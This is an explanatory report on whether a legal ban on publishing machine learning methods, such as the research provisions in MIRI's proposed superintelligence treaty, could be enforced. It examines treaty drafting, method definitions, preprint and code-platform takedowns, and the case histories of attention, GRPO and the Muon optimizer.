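# Could a Ban on Publishing Machine Learning Methods Be Enforced?

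## What would be banned and what enforcement means

A ban on publishing machine learning methods would make it illegal to share certain ways of building AI systems, whether in papers, code, teaching or talks. The idea comes from researchers and campaigners who want governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, because they expect humans to lose control of it. Most of their proposals focus on the specialized chips that AI developers use, which are expensive and come from few factories, but some would also restrict research. Restrictions on research are harder to enforce because some methods fit on a page and anyone with an internet connection can post them.

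### Methods, computation and capability

In machine learning, engineers write a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a procedure that changes those values a little at a time until the program does well on examples. The finished set of parameters is the trained model. The method used to produce it includes the architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), the optimizer (the rule for changing the parameters), the training objective (the score that training is meant to improve), and ways of preparing data or dividing the work among chips.

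Models and the methods used to make them can be published separately. A company may release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but keep its training method secret. A paper on a preprint server, a website such as arXiv that posts papers before or without peer review, can describe a training method even if no model is released.

A model's capability depends on the methods used to train it and the amount of computation that goes into training. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can take more than 10²⁵ of them. Better methods can substitute for more computation. If methods become *a* times as efficient, a training run of *C* operations produces a model roughly as capable as a run of *a* × *C* operations would have produced before. This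 reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability is called algorithmic progress. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which developers must report a run, accept monitoring or stop. It limits *C* but does not prevent *a* from growing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes restricting research as well as chips, because better methods would weaken a limit on chips alone. The agreement would put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold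 a year, the estimate they rely on, the limit would have to drop below a single chip within three years to restrict the same capabilities, and inspectors would soon have to check home computers. They also fear sudden jumps that give little warning, and approaches outside today's machine learning that might need far less computation. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but conclude that a halt requires it.

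### Article VIII in its two versions

MIRI's proposal is the most developed, and it exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues published the other version as an appendix to their November 2025 paper. Both versions put the research provisions in Article VIII and use the term "restricted research" for the work it covers.

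The website's *Article VIII* has five categories. The two on the design and manufacture of AI chips are the same in the paper, but the versions differ on software.

| | Website draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose methods | Any improvement in capability or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut computation |
| Decentralized training | All such methods, plus methods tuned for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the compute thresholds |
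| Paradigms beyond machine learning | The whole field | Work that would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| Application-specific research | No exemption | Lawful and encouraged, if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Who has the last word on the boundary | A 15-member council, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |

A treaty with the paper's narrower wording could stop only dramatic advances and let slow, steady progress continue. The website draft restricts an optimizer that saves a tenth of the computation in training a chatbot, but the paper's text probably allows it, since few people would call a 10% saving dramatic. Yet ten such savings, if they compound, would cut the total nearly threefold, and a threefold fall each year is the trend that led Scher and colleagues to restrict research. In their commentary, they take a broader position than in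 their article, writing that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

The exemption for applications raises a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues want to protect work in areas such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. That condition depends on a method's effects, regardless of its inventor's intent. A chemist who speeds up a drug-discovery model may, without knowing it, have found a method that also speeds up chatbots.

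A ban could also miss methods that work on a finished model. The *Tentative Draft* expressly excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as better prompting. The paper's text refers to methods "for training", although its commentary also counts advances in running a model as algorithmic progress.

Under both versions, an international office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue while governments monitor it and the division reviews it. Banned research is research that every member state must prevent on its territory. Neither text settles which topics belong in which class, and the boundaries can change without a new treaty. In the website draft, the agency's director-general may change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless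 the council approves it. A researcher could therefore submit a lawful paper and find its topic banned before the conference met.

Publishing is one of several activities the ban covers. Member states may not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, for example by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, or facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long because the work can cross borders. A company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they argue that each state should answer for its own part.

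Article VIII's restriction on publishing covers only banned research, so the article itself does not stop anyone from publishing the results of controlled research. It also binds states rather than individuals, so a student who posts a banned method would break only whatever law her government had passed to meet its treaty obligations. The article on penalties requires governments to deter people from conducting restricted research but does not mention publishing it, so each country would have to define the publishing offense itself.

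### Publishing, researching, using, possessing

A legislature could ban any of four acts, and the act it chooses determines what police or inspectors have to look for. Suppose a graduate student finds an optimizer that trains a language model to the usual standard with a third of the usual computation.

If a ban covers only publishing, a researcher who develops a new machine learning method may keep testing it, and her laboratory may train models with it. She may not post the paper, release the code, present the work in a seminar or send it to a friend abroad. The state can punish her after she discloses the method, or it can stop her beforehand with a legal order called a prior restraint. Under prepublication review, she must submit the manuscript to an authority and wait for permission.

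A ban on research would cover the experiments themselves. A researcher would commit the offense by running them, even if she never shared the results. Because the evidence would be on a private computer and not in a public preprint, the authorities would have to depend on informants, interviews and audits.

A ban on use would let anyone read about the optimizer but not train a model with it. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations (their agreement prohibits larger runs altogether). Inspectors would check that the developer uses only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of restricted research. Runs below 10²² operations need no approval, so the student could use her optimizer at that scale without an inspector seeing it.

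Finally, a ban on possession would make it an offense to hold the code or the notes, whoever wrote them. Neither MIRI version has such a rule for methods, though both forbid keeping large clusters of chips outside monitored sites. Possession would be harder to police for methods than for chips, because inspectors cannot seize what the student remembers.

Article VIII combines the bans on research and on publishing, and the whitelist adds a limited ban on use. If the student's optimizer leaks, the publication ban has failed for that method, but a developer who wants to use it in a large monitored run still has to get it past the inspectors.

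### Suppression, delay and exclusion

People who disagree about whether such a ban could work often have different outcomes in mind. The most demanding is suppression, which means that nobody outside an authorized group ever learns the method. A single leak defeats it, as does independent rediscovery by other people or AI systems.

Delay is a less demanding goal. Others still learn the method, but later than they would have without the ban, and the ban succeeds in proportion to the time gained. A ban can cause some delay even if a full paper leaks, because written instructions do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and contact with those who already have it.

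If the goal is to keep a method out of mainstream use, the ban succeeds as long as no lawful laboratory, funder or data center uses the method, even if it is common knowledge.

Suppose someone posts the student's optimizer anonymously nine months after she found it. The ban has failed at suppression, because no court order will make the method secret again, but it has delayed publication by nine months. It may still fully achieve exclusion, if no company will risk prosecution to cut its computing bill. A skeptic who says that nobody can recall an equation from the internet has a strong case against suppression, while a supporter who answers that investors will not fund an illegal training run is defending exclusion. Both can be right, and much of the argument over feasibility is between people who are discussing different goals.

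Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue mostly for the two weaker standards, exclusion and delay. For exclusion, they suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, and that it would help to push dangerous work outside accepted social norms. They also argue for delay, expecting legal restrictions to "dramatically hamper" rogue developers. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement acknowledges that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and gives this as the reason for relying mainly on control of hardware.

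Whether the weaker standards are good enough depends on how much computation a method needs. If the student's optimizer is dangerous only when run on thousands of chips, exclusion is enough, because anyone who knew the method and wanted to break the law would need a cluster that someone would probably notice. If a method would let a handful of people build a dangerous system on ordinary hardware, neither chip controls nor the compliance of lawful laboratories would stop them. The ban would then have to meet its hardest standard, suppression, or at least achieve a very long delay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on alternative kinds of AI might require only a few researchers and commonly available machines.

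### Legislation by December 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted or formally proposed a ban on publishing machine learning methods. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that target superintelligence itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, describes a permanent prohibition on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which could include a text like Article VIII. The summary contains no prohibition on publishing.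 An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targeted computation and would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI.

Prospects for the superintelligence bill are uncertain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans then controlled. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After the November elections gave Democrats an incoming majority, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that the bill was gaining support but that the party's moderates were still undecided.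 Wilkins says the bill would create a permit system in which the head of the new agency decides what counts as "advanced" AI and can revise that definition as the technology changes. Going by the sponsors' summary, the student could post her optimizer the day after the bill became law, but her laboratory would need a permit to test it on a model that the agency considered advanced.

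## How short a machine learning method can be

Several of the methods behind today's language models would fit in a text message, and the student's optimizer might too. This is an obvious reason to doubt that a publication ban could be enforced, since no website filter will reliably catch a line of algebra. The strength of this objection depends on what else a developer needs to use the line, and on whether an official could have recognized its importance before anyone had tried it.

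### Attention and GRPO, symbol by symbol

Attention is the central calculation of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote it as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The model first multiplies each token's vector by three tables of trained parameters to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are the tables of all the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.

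The raised T swaps the rows and columns of K, so multiplying Q by Kᵀ compares every query with every key. Each comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum, the score, is high when the vectors point in similar directions. Dot products tend to grow with the square root of d, the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would hamper training, so they divided the scores by √d.

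Softmax converts each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row. Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", the row for "it" might put most of its weight on "dog", and the new vector for "it" would consist mostly of the value computed from "dog".

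The attention formula has 16 characters. In *microgpt* (2026), the latest of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's pared-down language models for teaching, the code for attention takes three lines, about 235 characters, plus a five-line function for softmax. The whole program is 200 lines of plain Python with no outside library, and it covers everything from loading the data to generating text. Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency". His earlier minGPT took "only a few hundred lines", according to the programmer Simon Willison, but it relied on PyTorch, a large library of machine learning code. On a laptop, microgpt takes about a minute to train a model with 4,192 parameters on 32,000 first names, and the model then generates new names such as "kamon" and "karai".

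Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a more recent method, and it belongs to reinforcement learning: a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model R1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the grader gives each one a reward, r. The first step is to compute

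A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) is the group's average reward and std(r) is its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. A, the advantage, measures how much better an answer did than the others in its group. If one answer out of four is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

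min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A) − βD

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The symbol ρ is the probability that the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. For an answer with a positive advantage, raising ρ raises the total, so training makes its tokens more likely. For an answer with a negative advantage it makes them less likely. The clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, and together with min it removes the benefit of pushing a token's probability further than that in one round. A common choice for ε is 0.2. D measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

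The two expressions total 47 characters without spaces, or perhaps five lines of Python in a program that can already generate and grade answers. Neither count includes the definitions. Someone who didn't know what a standard deviation is would need a textbook first, but the people a publication ban is meant to restrain already know this material.

### What the equations leave out

Even a modest chatbot takes far more code than this. Karpathy's nanochat, a complete ChatGPT-style system, has about 8,000 lines. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that four hours on eight rented H100 chips, about $100, would train a model that can just about hold a conversation. For frontier models, Karpathy lists thousands of chips running for months, low-level code written for particular chips, and trillions of tokens of text that developers filter and mix across subjects. The right settings, such as how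 far each step should move the parameters, depend on the model's size and the data. A wrong setting can waste millions of dollars of computation, so teams run many smaller experiments first.

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong found out how much was missing from the published description of GRPO. In *DAPO* (2025), they applied the plain method to an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 30% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details. They made five changes, one at a time, and reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

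The changes were short too. One raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, because a limit of 0.2 was holding back unlikely tokens and the model's answers were becoming nearly identical. Another discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Every answer to such a question has the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. That change, the last of the five, raised the score from 42% to 50%. Finding out which changes to make took more work. The team also had to collect 17,000 mathematics problems and rewrite many of them so that the answer was a whole number a program could check. They then published the code, the data and the settings, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1.

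Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, needed a different kind of work. Older optimizers such as Adam adjust each parameter separately. Muon takes the proposed change to a whole table of parameters, X, and evens it out so that a few strong directions do not dominate. It does this by replacing X with

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

typically five times in a row, with a, b and c fixed at 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. The line is easy to run on one chip. In a large training run, however, each chip holds only a piece of the table, and Muon needs the whole of it. *Dion3* (2026) describes early versions in which many chips repeated the same calculation, whose cost grows with the cube of the table's width. *Gram Newton-Schulz* is devoted to reorganizing that single line so that it runs faster on modern chips.

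These cases suggest sorting methods by what a developer needs besides the description. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a MIRI study, catalogued 36 methods used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include FlashAttention, which gives the same result as the attention formula but arranges the work to suit a chip's memory, and ZeRO, which divides a training run's working data among many chips. Testing ZeRO took hardware equal to about 50 H100s but very little total computation.

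| What the method needs | Examples | What a publication ban could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or an equation | Attention; GRPO | The first disclosure, but very little afterwards |
| A code base | FlashAttention; ZeRO | Well-maintained code, for a time, but probably not the idea behind it |
| Data or infrastructure | A filtered mixture of training text; a large collection of reinforcement learning tasks with automatic graders | Much of it, as long as nobody releases the files |

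Length has little effect on how easily something can be copied, since 8,000 lines of code can be sent over the internet about as easily as 16 characters. It matters more for memory, because a researcher who leaves a laboratory can remember GRPO but not a trillion tokens of filtered text. Long code also has to be updated as chips change, and a ban could drive away the companies that pay for that work.

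A ban looks most enforceable for data and infrastructure, but companies already keep much of that secret for commercial reasons. *DAPO*, for example, states that the key details of leading reasoning models were concealed. A legal ban would therefore have a smaller effect than the table alone suggests, although it would add penalties for leaks and bind companies that now choose to publish.

### The censor's definition problem

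A ban also needs a definition that researchers can follow and courts can apply. The simplest definition would be a list of forbidden formulas. If a regulator had listed the formula for attention in 2017, the ban would also have covered a statistical method from 1964.

For a single token with query q, attention produces the weighted average

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The sign Σ means "add up over all tokens", q·kᵢ is the dot product of the query with token i's key, and exp(x) is *e* to the power x. The statisticians Nadaraya and Watson, working on a different problem, had each proposed a way to estimate one quantity from another without assuming that a straight line connects them. To estimate the typical wage at age 40 from a survey, their method averages everyone's wage but gives more weight to people close to 40. A function called a kernel, K, sets the weight. For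 an age x, and survey respondents with ages xᵢ and wages yᵢ, the estimate is

Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The formula becomes attention when the query replaces the age x, the keys replace the respondents' ages, the values replace their wages, and K is exp(q·k/√d). Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, work through the case in which every query and key has length 1, so the squared distance between a query and a key is 2 − 2q·k. Statisticians often use the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2h²), where h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Substituting the squared distance turns this kernel into exp(q·k/h²) multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, and setting h² = √d gives the transformer's formula exactly.

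A rule against softmax weights learned from data would have covered work in statistics as well as the transformer. A drafter could propose such a rule because the transformer learns its queries and keys from data, whereas the survey method uses ages as recorded. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text for economists, describes the transformer in those terms, as a smoother whose kernel is tuned during training. But *Supervised learning pays attention* (2025), by the biostatisticians Craig and Tibshirani, added softmax attention weights to the lasso, a standard method for making predictions from a table of figures. Their version learns which rows of the table resemble each other and fits a separate model for each prediction. It beat the ordinary lasso on 11 of 12 public data sets, none of which had more than 2,000 rows.

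The same rule would miss real substitutes for attention. Santos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with others that give distant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Their formulas don't contain the usual softmax, but their models performed competitively on language tasks. Rules covering other methods would have similar problems. The first step of GRPO computes a z-score, which is taught in introductory statistics courses, and numerical analysts had studied the calculation inside Muon for decades.

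A workable rule would therefore have to depend on a method's purpose or its effect. Researchers could easily satisfy a purpose test, sometimes honestly. Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer mainly on translation, the kind of application that MIRI's November 2025 text would encourage, and DeepSeek presented GRPO in a paper about mathematics. Both versions of MIRI's text rely mostly on effects, which deals with the overlap with statistics but requires someone to predict a method's effect from a manuscript.

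### Judging a method before anyone has used it

A reviewer reading the transformer paper in 2017 would have seen that the smaller of its two models beat a leading Google system at translating English into German with about a seventh of the training computation. The reviewer could reasonably have blocked the paper under a rule against methods that "dramatically" cut computation. But the same results table lists a rival design, based on convolutions, that beat the Google system with less than half of that system's training computation. Large language models were later built on the transformer, and the rival design is now a minor one. The table gave the reviewer a reason to prefer the transformer for translation, but little basis for predicting that it would lead to chatbots.

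After two years of results, specialists still disagree about how much Muon helps and why. *Muon optimizer*, Jordan's project page for the code, advertises a gain of more than 30% in how much a model learns from a given amount of data. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested eleven optimizers because earlier comparisons had often tuned the new method more carefully than the old one. According to the technical notes *Muon*, the retest found an advantage of 1.3 to 1.4 times in small models and only about 1.1 times in larger ones. By then companies had trained very large models with Muon. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) then challenged the usual explanation of why it works, finding that random versions of its central step did just as well and crediting its success to well-chosen step sizes. A reviewer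 with one manuscript and a deadline would have much less evidence than these specialists, and would be doing little better than guessing.

An official enforcing the ban could order tests of a method, but small-scale tests can mislead. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, cautions that a method may lose its advantage in models with billions of parameters. Other methods show their full gain only at large scale. A method's value also depends on the other methods used with it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the savings from a series of well-known changes to language models. Multiplying the individual savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but the measured reduction from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. Most of the changes cut computation by less than half on their own, and a handful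 accounted for most of the gains.

When important methods are rare, even a good reviewer will block mostly unimportant ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 manuscripts contain a method that matters, and that reviewers catch 8 of them while wrongly blocking a tenth of the rest. They would block 107 papers, only 8 of which contain important methods, and 2 important methods would still be published. Stricter review could catch those two as well, but it would also block many more harmless papers.

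### The argument from simplicity

The claim that methods are too simple to suppress can be set out in six steps.

1. Many important methods have short descriptions.
2. Anyone can copy, memorize or hide a short description at almost no cost.
3. So once a method is public, no government can make it secret again.
4. Anyone who has the description can use the method.
5. People who want better methods will know which descriptions are worth using.
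6. So a publication ban cannot stop better methods from spreading.

The argument is sound as far as the third step. No law could make secret again the methods that are already widely known, such as attention and Muon, which is now part of PyTorch. But a ban would mostly concern methods that only one laboratory knows. For even a short one to appear online, someone who has signed a contract and fears prosecution still has to decide to post it.

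A description of a method is not always enough to let someone use it. *DAPO* reports an initial score 17 points below DeepSeek's, even though its team had the GRPO equations, a capable open-weight model and plenty of chips. Closing the gap took skill and equipment, and a student working alone may have neither.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people will know which descriptions are worth using. A method with a short description is easy to copy, but researchers still have to find out which of thousands of short ideas work. A list of every possible 16-character formula would include attention, but nobody could use the list. Researchers narrow the field by reading each other's experiments, repeating them and noticing what large companies adopt. A publication ban would cut off much of that evidence, which is probably the most it could do to slow algorithmic progress.

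Developers could replace some of the evidence with their own tests. A nanochat run costs $100, so trying 1,000 ideas once each would cost $100,000. A small company could afford that, but the ideas that succeeded might not work at larger scale. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 methods in his catalogue could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. But his figures come from published experiments and leave out failed attempts, which account for much of the cost of finding out what works.

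The missing evidence can also leak in as few as five words. An employee can tell someone "Their best model uses Muon" without revealing an equation. The authorities might give away similar evidence, because they have to tell researchers what is forbidden. In the example of the 1,000 manuscripts, about one in 13 of the 107 ideas the reviewers blocked would be important, compared with one in 100 of all the ideas, so a list of the blocked ideas would help anyone searching for the important ones.

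## Preprint servers, code repositories and informal channels

A graduate student who wants to share a new optimizer could post a paper, release the code, write a blog post or tell a friend. A government can enforce a ban more easily on a large platform, which has an office and staff who answer legal letters, than in a private conversation.

### Getting a paper onto arXiv

Most machine learning researchers would start with arXiv. A researcher uploads a file and chooses a subject category, and a volunteer moderator checks that the paper is scholarly and on topic, but not whether its results are correct. If it is the researcher's first paper in the field, an established arXiv author must also endorse them. According to Library Learning Space (2026), this rule took effect on January 21, 2026; before then, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. Endorsers should look at the paper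 but need not read it in detail.

The blogger fi-le (2026) checked 63,847 papers and found a median delay of one working day between submission and announcement in most of the categories listed. After the announcement the student can withdraw her paper, but the earlier version stays online. Anyone can also download arXiv's papers in bulk, so an unknown number of copies exist elsewhere. arXiv has announced that two outside organizations, Portico and the German national library of science and technology in Hannover, will preserve its holdings (Library Technology Guides, 2026). The German copy is a "dark archive", a backup that readers cannot normally open. An American court could order arXiv, a US non-profit, to delete a paper, but the order would not by itself bind the German library.

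A ban would therefore have to stop papers before they are announced, and the number of papers looks like a serious obstacle. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The machine learning category had at least 3,460 entries for January 2026, and arXiv listed 121 new papers in it on one Friday in June.

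A government could handle this many papers, even though volunteers are overwhelmed. If paid reviewers spent half an hour on each paper, September's intake would take about 20,000 hours, or a month's work for some 126 full-time staff, which is fewer than many agencies employ. Judging which methods will matter would be harder, as it was with the transformer paper in 2017.

### What arXiv's own rules achieved

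arXiv has recently shown how quickly a server can close itself to a whole class of papers. On October 31, 2025, its computer science section announced that it would consider review articles, which summarize other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv would probably reject papers without it. No law was necessary.

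That filter was easier to apply than a ban on methods would be. A moderator can usually recognize a review article from its abstract, but a paper about a restricted optimizer looks much like a paper about a permitted one. Moderators applying the filter could also rely on a journal or conference to have already done the difficult judging, and moderators enforcing a ban would not have that help.

Some of the excluded papers could be posted elsewhere. Stanford's library invited Stanford authors to deposit their review and position papers in its repository, SDR, and receive a permanent identifier immediately. The number of new computer science papers on arXiv fell from 13,732 in October 2025 to 11,386 in November, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*. The rule may have contributed, but the number had also fallen by more than a thousand between June and July, before the rule existed.

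In 2026 arXiv moved from restricting types of paper to penalizing the people who submit them. Authors who submit unchecked AI output can lose access for a year under a policy that Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, dates to May. The evidence arXiv looks for includes invented references. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, so each has a reason to check the manuscript. CERN Courier (2026) quoted arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as saying that screening tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users react. A government could use the same penalty, since researchers value their access to arXiv, but people would also adapt to get past its screening.

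On October 1 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count toward the limit, as 闻乐 (2026) explained for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The blogger telescoper (2026) immediately noticed that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, but it shows that a server can restrict individuals without reducing total submissions.

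### Conferences, code hosts and model releases

If arXiv refused the student's paper, she could send it to a conference. The largest machine learning conferences manage submissions on a website called OpenReview. One of them, NeurIPS, received more than 21,000 submissions for its 2025 meeting and recruited about 20,000 reviewers. Another, ICLR, posts submissions without the authors' names during review. The organizers could screen papers before posting them, but several strangers would still review the student's method before anyone decided whether to publish it.

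She could also put the code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, or on Hugging Face, which hosts trained models and data sets. Both are American companies that store projects with a system called Git. Cloning a Git project copies its files and, by default, its history of changes. GitHub users can also fork a project, which creates a linked copy under their own accounts.

GitHub already has a procedure for removing material, based on US copyright law. A copyright owner sends a notice identifying the infringing files. If the problem affects only part of a project, GitHub typically gives the project's owner about a day to fix it, then disables access if the owner does not act. The project's owner can object, and GitHub then restores the project after about two weeks unless the complainant goes to court. A notice against one project does not cover its forks unless the complainant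 includes them. GitHub publishes the notices it receives.

In October 2020 the American recording industry used a notice of this kind against youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos. GitHub disabled the project and the forks named in the notice. Users uploaded new copies, and one user made the code appear inside GitHub's public collection of takedown notices by exploiting the way the site stores forks. GitHub restored the project in November after its lawyers reconsidered the complaint.

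The copyright takedown procedure has a more basic gap for machine learning methods, because copyright protects the student's code but not the method it carries out. Anyone may write new code for the same optimizer. A publication ban would need its own takedown law. Platforms enforcing it could not rely on matching files, because software that recognizes exact copies of her program would miss the same five lines rewritten in another programming language.

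Releasing an open-weight model also discloses some of the methods behind it. For other people to run the model, the company has to supply or describe the calculations that use its parameters, and these reveal the architecture. Nobody needs the optimizer to run the finished model. A ban that allowed companies to release models but not training methods could therefore keep an optimizer out of the release, but it could not hide a new form of attention. Many companies also choose to describe their training methods in a technical report, which they can post on their own website if arXiv declines it.

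### Blogs, chat groups and conversation

Researchers also spread important methods without a paper. Rotary position embedding, which gives a transformer information about the order of its tokens, appeared on Jianlin Su's Chinese-language blog in early 2021, before the paper now usually cited for it. Most open-weight language models now use it. In June 2023 a pseudonymous Reddit user proposed changing one constant in the method, which let existing models process longer texts without retraining. The same person and several collaborators released a paper about two months later.

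Reddit could have deleted that post, and a hosting company could take down a blog, but each would have to notice the material first. Operators of chat services such as Discord can read and remove messages. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted app such as Signal cannot read them, so only a member of the group could report the student. A university can cancel her lecture or refuse to record it, but nobody can screen what she tells a colleague over lunch.

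Platforms have the most control over the channels with the widest reach. A post on social media can reach most of the field in a day, whereas a lunch conversation reaches one person, who may not remember the exact constants. Platform control therefore helps a ban aimed at delay or exclusion much more than one aimed at suppression.

### How Muon spread

Keller Jordan introduced Muon, the optimizer whose central line appeared in the previous section, in a public contest in October 2024. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and they share their code and training logs on GitHub so that others can repeat the run. *Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. In December Jordan explained the method on his personal website. He later said he had not written a formal paper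 because he trusted speed records more than papers about new optimizers.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried Muon on larger models and found that it needed two changes. One was weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. The other corrected the size of the steps. When Muon evens out the change to a table with *A* rows and *B* columns, a typical entry in the result has a size of about

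1/√max(*A*, *B*)

where max(*A*, *B*) is the larger of the two numbers. In a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical entry is 1/64, so large tables move less than small ones. Moonshot multiplied the change by

0.2√max(*A*, *B*)

which is 12.8 for that table and brings the typical entry to 0.2. The result is the same for a table of any shape, and it is close to what AdamW, the standard optimizer, produces. PyTorch now includes this correction as an option, and its documentation explains the benefit: developers can keep the step sizes they have already tuned for AdamW.

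Moonshot published these changes in February 2025, with code and a trained model. In July it released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers had found that attention scores could grow out of control when they trained with Muon at that scale, so they added a rule that shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys whenever a score exceeds 100. They called the combination MuonClip and described it in the model's technical report. Hobbyists passed the news along. For example, the Hugging Face forum post *First instalment the Muon Optimizer tutorial series* promotes a step-by-step guide and mentions MuonClip's role in the Kimi model.

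| Step | Channel | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed record, October 2024 | GitHub, social media | Jordan; GitHub, if it had recognized the method |
| Explanation, December 2024 | Personal website | Jordan; the web host |
| Larger tests, February 2025 | arXiv, GitHub, Hugging Face | Moonshot; the Chinese government; each platform, for its own copy |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Hugging Face, GitHub, arXiv | Moonshot; the Chinese government; whoever supplied the chips |
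| Inclusion in PyTorch, 2025 | Standard software library | PyTorch's maintainers |

Muon went from a contest entry to use in training a trillion-parameter model in nine months. No journal, conference or preprint server had to approve it before Moonshot adopted it, so a ban enforced through them would have come too late. Jordan could have published the first two steps from almost any country.

The later steps would have been easier to stop. They required a company with a known address and a large number of chips, and they gave other developers evidence that the method worked at scale. If China had forbidden Moonshot from using Muon or publishing its results, the rest of the world would still have had Jordan's equations and the contest record. Some laboratories would probably have tested the method privately. But each would have had to discover the two corrections and the problem with attention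 scores for itself, and a company that tried the original version on a large model might have concluded that it didn't work.

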